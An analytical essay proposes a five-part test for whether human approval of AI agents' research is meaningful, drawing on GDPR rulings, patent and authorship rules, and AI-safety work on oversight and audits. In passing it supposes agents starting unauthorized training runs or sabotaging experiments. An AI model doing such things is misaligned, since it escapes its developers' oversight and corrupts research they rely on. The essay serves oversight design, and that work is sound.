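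Under European regulators' guidelines, a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR "by fabricating human involvement", as quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a page from Spain's data protection agency. An employee who routinely applies automatic profiles without influencing the result doesn't count as human involvement. Oversight has to be more than "a token gesture", and the person responsible must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The company should also record how far people are involved and at what stage.

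The guidelines don't say how much influence is enough. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) concedes that nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that the United Kingdom has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles. These put the phrase "meaningful human involvement" into law, but people can still argue about what it means.

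The Court of Justice of the European Union first interpreted Article 22 in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked for the data behind that information, SCHUFA gave her her credit score and outlined how it was calculated, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the score plays "a determining role" in whether the lender grants credit. According to the German court that had referred the case, lenders almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

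The CJEU worried that companies could otherwise get around the law by splitting a decision in two. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA wouldn't owe the woman an explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A project with a nominal approver can have the same gap. The approver may be unable to explain a conclusion for which they alone are formally responsible, even though the agents can explain it.

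Article 22 doesn't apply to the example project, because a text filter has no legal effect on anyone. SCHUFA also has a weakness as a model for judging research. The researcher accepted all six of the agents' conclusions, so the agents' drafts arguably played a determining role, but a careful reviewer would also have accepted all six if they were excellent. The Court didn't have to decide how closely a bank employee must examine an application before the score no longer determines the result.

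Some reviewers had the formal power to change a decision but couldn't easily use it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three groups to decide how much help they got. Advisers at the job centers could override it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automatically generated demands to repay welfare benefits. Many sent the demands without proper review because their targets rewarded the number sent.

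The EDPS suggests a "presumption of automation by default" where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organization using the system should then supervise it as if it were operating on its own. The EDPS offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law. The presumption could be useful in AI research because it provides a default assumption when evidence about a reviewer is incomplete, as it often will be.

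### Inventors, authors and weapons operators

Under American patent law, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention, meaning whoever formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. Only people can be inventors. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance that required a person to have contributed significantly to any invention made with AI, as judged by a test that courts apply to human co-inventors. Giving an AI system a problem, recognizing the value of its output, or overseeing the system was not enough by itself. But someone could qualify by, for example, writing a prompt designed to draw out a particular solution.

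The office withdrew this guidance in November 2025. Its replacement treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and drops the co-inventor test for a person who works only with AI, because there is no second human inventor to compare them with. To be an inventor, that person must still have conceived the invention. The researcher in the example would struggle to claim a patent on the filter under either version, because the paragraph they wrote on Monday set a problem and the agents formed the definite idea that solved it. But the office normally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, so the question may never come up unless a rival challenges the patent.

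The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets four conditions for authorship of a paper. An author must have contributed substantially to the design of the work or to its data and their interpretation, drafted the paper or revised it critically, approved the final version, and accepted accountability for all of it. Approval is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and general supervision of a research group doesn't earn authorship by itself either. However, journals depend largely on what authors tell them. Wislar and colleagues surveyed authors who had published in six leading medical journals in 2008 and found that about 18% of the articles had an honorary author, who had not done enough to qualify.

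Diplomats and campaigners have debated "meaningful human control" of weapons since about 2013, when the British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase. The group argued that someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, doesn't really control the weapon. Governments have never agreed on a definition. American policy instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which lets commanders exercise much of that judgment before they release a weapon. Researchers can likewise exercise judgment before AI agents start work, for example by specifying what result would convince them.

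### Four safeguards that don't depend on approval

AI researchers have also noticed that approval needs a definition. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, start from the 2024 red line against AI systems that improve themselves without human approval and assistance. They remark that the criteria for meaningful approval "remain unclear", but instead of supplying them, they recommend four safeguards based on a two-day workshop with 20 experts:

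- The developer should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its systems, even when agents do that work.
- It should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorized training runs.
- It should quickly tell its home government about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research.
- Its security should be strong enough to stop both people and AI systems from stealing its critical software.

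Developers should have the measures on understanding and computing power in place by the time agents automate most of their research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues say a company has reached that point if it would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. This definition doesn't depend on human approval, so a company with 300 projects like the example might well have reached that point even though a person approved every step.

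The recommendation about understanding comes closest to a standard for approvers. Clymer and colleagues want developers to "fully understand" how their models came about, not just know the facts, and to let AI systems judge safety evidence only if there is a compelling reason to trust them. But the recommendation covers only safety-critical details, and people could disagree about whether the text filter is one. The filter may only save computing power, or it may remove text that would have affected how the next model behaves. The four safeguards would make nominal approval less dangerous, but a company would still need another way to recognize when approval is nominal.

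### A criterion in five parts

The criterion below combines the legal and scholarly tests with the methods for measuring review. No regulator, court or AI company has adopted it. Under this criterion, a person's contribution to a research decision is meaningful if all five parts hold.

| The person | Observable indicator | Similar existing demand |
|---|---|---|
| Originates the decision or chooses among real alternatives | A dated note with the idea, or a record of the options the person saw | Patent law's conception, and contribution to design under the ICMJE rules |
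| Has the time and information to judge | Time spent, compared with the amount to read, and whether the person opened the results behind the summary | The regulators' demand that the person consider all relevant data |
| Understands the work | The result of a comprehension audit | The developer's understanding, in *Bare Minimum Mitigations* |
| Can refuse at bearable cost | What happened after earlier refusals, and what targets the person has to meet | Authority to change the decision, under the European guidelines |
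| Measurably alters results | The catch rate in a seeded-error test, or repeated reruns with every approval granted | Actual influence on the result, under the same guidelines |

An alternative is real if the agents could have carried it out and the company would have let them. For a conclusion, rejecting it counts as an alternative if the person knew what result would have made them reject it. Without this allowance, even the close reviewer who left the design to the agents would fail. He should pass for the conclusion but not for the design, while the colleague who just clicks to approve should fail.

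Whether a person can refuse without repercussions is probably the hardest part to observe. The EDPS reports on a study of AI recommendations in hiring and lending, which the European Commission's research center ran with 1,400 professionals. The participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests openly. An approver at an AI company might likewise sense that refusals are unwelcome, even if nobody forbids them. An assessor could ask what happened after the last ten refusals in a department, including whether a manager overruled them and how long the projects were delayed. If there were no refusals, the assessor could interview the staff.

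To judge whether a reviewer alters results, the assessor needs a pass mark high enough to exclude poor reviewers but low enough that adequate ones rarely fail by chance. Suppose a test has 20 planted flaws and an adequate reviewer catches half of all flaws. With a pass mark of ten, that reviewer would fail about 41% of the time. With a pass mark of seven, they would pass about 94% of the time, while a reviewer who catches only 15% of flaws would pass about 2% of the time. The assessor also needs to limit how often a reviewer can reject sound work and still pass.

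Requiring all five parts is strict, but each prevents a failure that the others don't. A person won't stop a flawed experiment if they understand it but aren't free to refuse it, or if they're free to refuse it but don't understand it. For the same reason, if one employee on a team understands the code and another has the authority to refuse it, the two have to talk before the approval.

However, this strict standard will fail some good reviewers. If each of the five indicators wrongly fails a good reviewer 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, the reviewer will fail at least one of them 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). A poor result on one indicator should therefore lead to a closer look before anyone concludes that the project was autonomous. An exception is a result that leaves little room for error, such as three hours spent reading 75 hours' worth of code.

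### Which decisions have to pass

A reasonable rule is that people must contribute meaningfully to the research question and to each conclusion the company acts on. Requiring this for every decision would make delegation impossible, because the researcher would have to choose among versions of all 120 code changes, which nobody asks of the head of a human team. People don't have to write or even read most of the code, but they need to understand the parts that the conclusions depend on. The company should say in advance which conclusions it will act on, so that it can't leave out the badly reviewed ones later.

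The table applies the criterion to the example project's question, code and sixth conclusion, which is that the stricter filter saves computing power. The code is included for comparison, since the rule doesn't require it to pass.

| Part | Question | Code | Sixth conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originates or chooses | Met. The researcher wrote Monday's paragraph. | Failed. The agents offered one version of each change. | Unknown. The researcher may or may not have known what result would justify refusal. |
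| Time and information | Met, since nothing suggests the researcher had to hurry. | Failed. Reading it carefully would have taken 75 hours. | Unknown. The researcher may have spent 25 minutes on it or only one. |
| Understands | Probably met. | Unknown, but unlikely for most of it. | Unknown. Nobody has examined the researcher. |
| Can refuse at bearable cost | Met. The researcher could have ended the project. | Probably met. Two refusals went through. | Unknown. The researcher never refused a conclusion. |
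| Alters results | Unknown. Nobody has tried giving the agents only a general goal. | Failed, if most of the planted flaws were in code. | Unknown. It changed in one rerun, but chance could explain that. |

The researcher caught three of the 20 planted flaws, well below a pass mark of seven, but the assessor should check which three. If only three of the 20 were flawed conclusions and the researcher caught all of them, that would suggest the researcher sensibly skimmed the code and studied what mattered. If all three were coding slips, there would be no evidence that the researcher could recognize a false conclusion.

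The researcher therefore deserves provisional credit for the question, but nobody can tell whether they contributed meaningfully to the sixth conclusion. How to treat the project depends on who bears the burden of proof. If critics must show that the approval was not meaningful, a company can protect itself by keeping poor records. Under the EDPS's presumption of automation, the project would count as autonomous until the company showed otherwise, which gives the company a reason to investigate. The presumption will sometimes be wrong, but here an error would be easy to correct. The researcher could answer an auditor's questions about the conclusion in an hour or two, and the assessor could plant more flawed conclusions over the following weeks.

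### Ceremonial work

A company that wanted to meet the criteria could add work that only looks like a contribution. It might offer the researcher three filters, two of them obviously hopeless, gray out the "approve" button for ten minutes, or expect reviewers to refuse one request in 20. Each of these measures does harm. For example, if the agents waited ten minutes for each of the week's 166 requests, they would lose almost 28 hours, and the research would be no better.

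One professor quoted in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) said that once AI can do complete research cycles, people will be the bottleneck and "the companies will try to remove the humans". A company under that pressure might keep people involved in name only and make their role as small as the rules allow.

The main protection against token review is measuring its effect on results. A ten-minute delay wouldn't help a reviewer meet the criterion if they spent it looking at something else, and refusals made to fill a quota would turn out to be refusals of sound work. To check whether a researcher's choice of filters was real, the assessor could have the agents run one the researcher rejected. Reviewers could still learn to recognize planted flaws without getting better at finding real ones, so people outside the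 project would have to keep writing new kinds. The criterion can make token review take more effort than real review in many cases, but probably not in all.

### Justified trust

A rule that rewards human corrections could also penalize a company for having good agents. Suppose only one code change in 1,000 has a serious flaw. At 120 changes a week, a flaw would appear about every eight weeks, and the researcher would have to read for 625 hours to find it. The researcher could sensibly stop reading most of the code, and a criterion that treated this as negligence would push people into wasteful work.

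The seeded-error test solves part of the problem. The conscientious reviewer who found nothing to correct in a month would pass, because she would notice a planted flaw even though the agents had made no real ones. Her contribution is what she would have done if the work had been bad. A researcher who has stopped reading would still fail, however good their reasons for stopping.

That result is acceptable if failing means only that people no longer contribute to the decision, not that the research is bad or that the researcher did anything wrong. Whether the company is right to trust its agents is a separate question. Answering it requires evidence about how often the agents err, and somebody has to keep checking samples to get that evidence. A company that has it can openly argue that autonomous research is safe, but shouldn't be able to avoid that argument by pointing to approvals that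 had no effect.

### Doubts about concrete red lines

Turning a vague worry into a measurable rule risks measuring the wrong thing. Field and colleagues often heard this objection when they interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025. Participants disagreed about whether red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a major response, were a good idea. A forecaster said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that motivated it. A former employee of a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because everyone can see what they require.

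Participants also worried about timing and enforcement. One thought a red line would hold back useful work if drawn too early and would be useless when the danger arrived if drawn too late. Another called verification "a nightmare". Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often without being asked about it, and proposed mandatory reports on how far companies have automated AI research.

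The survey can't show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, chosen partly through personal contacts, and a single author developed the themes. The interviews also took place before AI took on much of the research at companies such as Anthropic, so some participants may have changed their minds. Still, the forecaster's point applies to the five-part criterion. Reading time, catch rates and refusals are concrete measures, but all three could look good while the danger grows. A company whose researchers contribute meaningfully to every decision might still make AI progress five times as fast, leaving everyone else just as little time to respond.

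The criterion is therefore unsuitable as a red line for the dangers of AI research in general. It only tests whether human approval is evidence of human involvement, so a company would still need a threshold for speed. For people who prefer transparency to limits, a company could also publish how its projects did on each of the five parts. Readers would learn far more from that than from a statement that people had approved everything.

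### Asking only what the AI could do unaided

A simpler proposal is to ignore the human and ask only what the AI could do alone. If agents could have produced the filter without the researcher, it hardly matters how carefully the researcher read. Several company thresholds already take this approach. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* comes close to it. Its safeguards on government disclosure and security apply once agents could rapidly improve AI to catastrophic capabilities with "little human assistance", which Clymer and colleagues define as help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. They give one year as an example of "rapidly", and the agents must be able to do it with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training.

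This proposal has advantages. A company cannot pass a capability test by adding human approvals. It could also quickly drop its human reviewers while the model's abilities stayed the same, so safeguards that depend on the reviewers could suddenly become inadequate. Theft is an even stronger reason for the proposal. Clymer and colleagues warn that attackers who stole critical AI software could build more powerful systems without assembling a talented research staff, and these attackers would not have the original company's careful reviewers.

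But an assessor still needs evidence of what the agents can do alone, and the most realistic evidence would come from letting them run whole projects without intervention. That is an approve-all comparison, so the simpler proposal requires some of the same expensive work. A capability test also can't distinguish between two companies that use the same model if one reviews the agents' conclusions and the other approves them without review. The second company is more likely to build its next model on a false result, or to miss an agent that sabotages an experiment.

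Nominal approval may even do the most damage when the AI is not good enough to work alone. Agents that make frequent mistakes need a reviewer, and a company whose reviewer approves work without checking it will let those mistakes through. A threshold based on what agents can do unaided wouldn't cover this case, because these agents would fall below it.

| | People contribute meaningfully | People approve in name only |
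|---|---|---|
| AI could do the research unaided | People can still stop a bad project, but the company or a thief could do without them. | The research is autonomous in practice, whatever the records show. |
| AI could not do it unaided | AI assists the researchers. | Mistakes that need a human reviewer go uncorrected, and a capability test gives no warning. |

The two approaches fit different decisions. A developer deciding how well to protect a model against theft should look at what the model could do unaided. But a developer that claims people oversee its research can support that claim only with evidence about those people.

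### Who could apply the criterion

Companies have the best access to their own records and could apply the criterion routinely, but they have the most to gain from a lenient result. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to bring in outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither pledge includes testing whether people understand the work. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to test this, because they could read code, inspect approval logs and talk to researchers who still remember the project well.

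Evaluators could keep the work manageable by examining a sample of projects. Each project might take 65 hours, with 45 for the comprehension audit and 20 for writing the planted flaws. Seventeen projects a quarter would take about 1,100 hours, roughly what METR's team spent during its 11 weeks at Anthropic. Repeated reruns would require additional resources, mostly computing power, so evaluators would have to reserve them for a few important conclusions.

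Evaluators who depend on a company for access may hesitate to publish bad news about it. Bodkin and colleagues add that few organizations have the necessary expertise, and that these organizations have very few AI companies to work for. They consider the strongest remedy to be mandatory audits in which the company can't choose its auditor. Governments already test people's knowledge in other dangerous industries, such as when they license nuclear reactor operators. Knowledge of AI research would be harder to test, because reactor operators work with systems that engineers understand well. Regulators have been slow to cover AI agents. American banking regulators have long required banks to check the models they rely on, but excluded generative and agentic AI from their 2026 guidance.

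Governments could start with confidential reporting instead of a full audit. Chan and colleagues recommend this, perhaps with governments publishing only industry-wide totals, and suggest that companies could report their use of AI in high-stakes decisions. If companies also had to report how many of those decisions a person had examined, officials could see whether approval was becoming nominal across the industry without learning any company's research secrets.

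### What should follow from a failure

If a project does not meet the criteria, the company should count it as autonomous wherever the difference between assisted and autonomous research matters. For instance, Anthropic's duty to report on models that it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" would then cover several hundred projects like the one in the example, even though each had 164 approvals. The company should also stop citing those approvals as a reason to trust the results. Neither step would slow the research, and together they would remove most of the benefit that the company gets from nominal approval.

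The next step depends on what the company wants to do with the result. In the example, somebody who understands the filter should check the sixth conclusion before the company uses it to train another model. Checking the other five may not be worth the effort. If the researcher failed for lack of time, the company could give each approver fewer projects. If the problem was the consequences of refusing, the company would have to change its targets or its managers' behavior, and more training for the researcher wouldn't help.

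The company shouldn't punish the researcher in this case, just as it shouldn't after a failed comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues mention the "moral crumple zone", the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term for cases in which a person takes the blame for a system they couldn't really control. A company that sends one person 166 requests a week and then disciplines them for not reading everything would fit her description.

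Failures across a large share of projects call for a stronger response, because the company can no longer rely on its staff to notice a dangerous experiment. By then, it should already have the monitoring of computing power that *Bare Minimum Mitigations* recommends. If it doesn't, it should limit how many projects its agents may run at once until it does. It should set the threshold for this limit in advance, because after a bad result it would have a strong incentive to judge the result acceptable.
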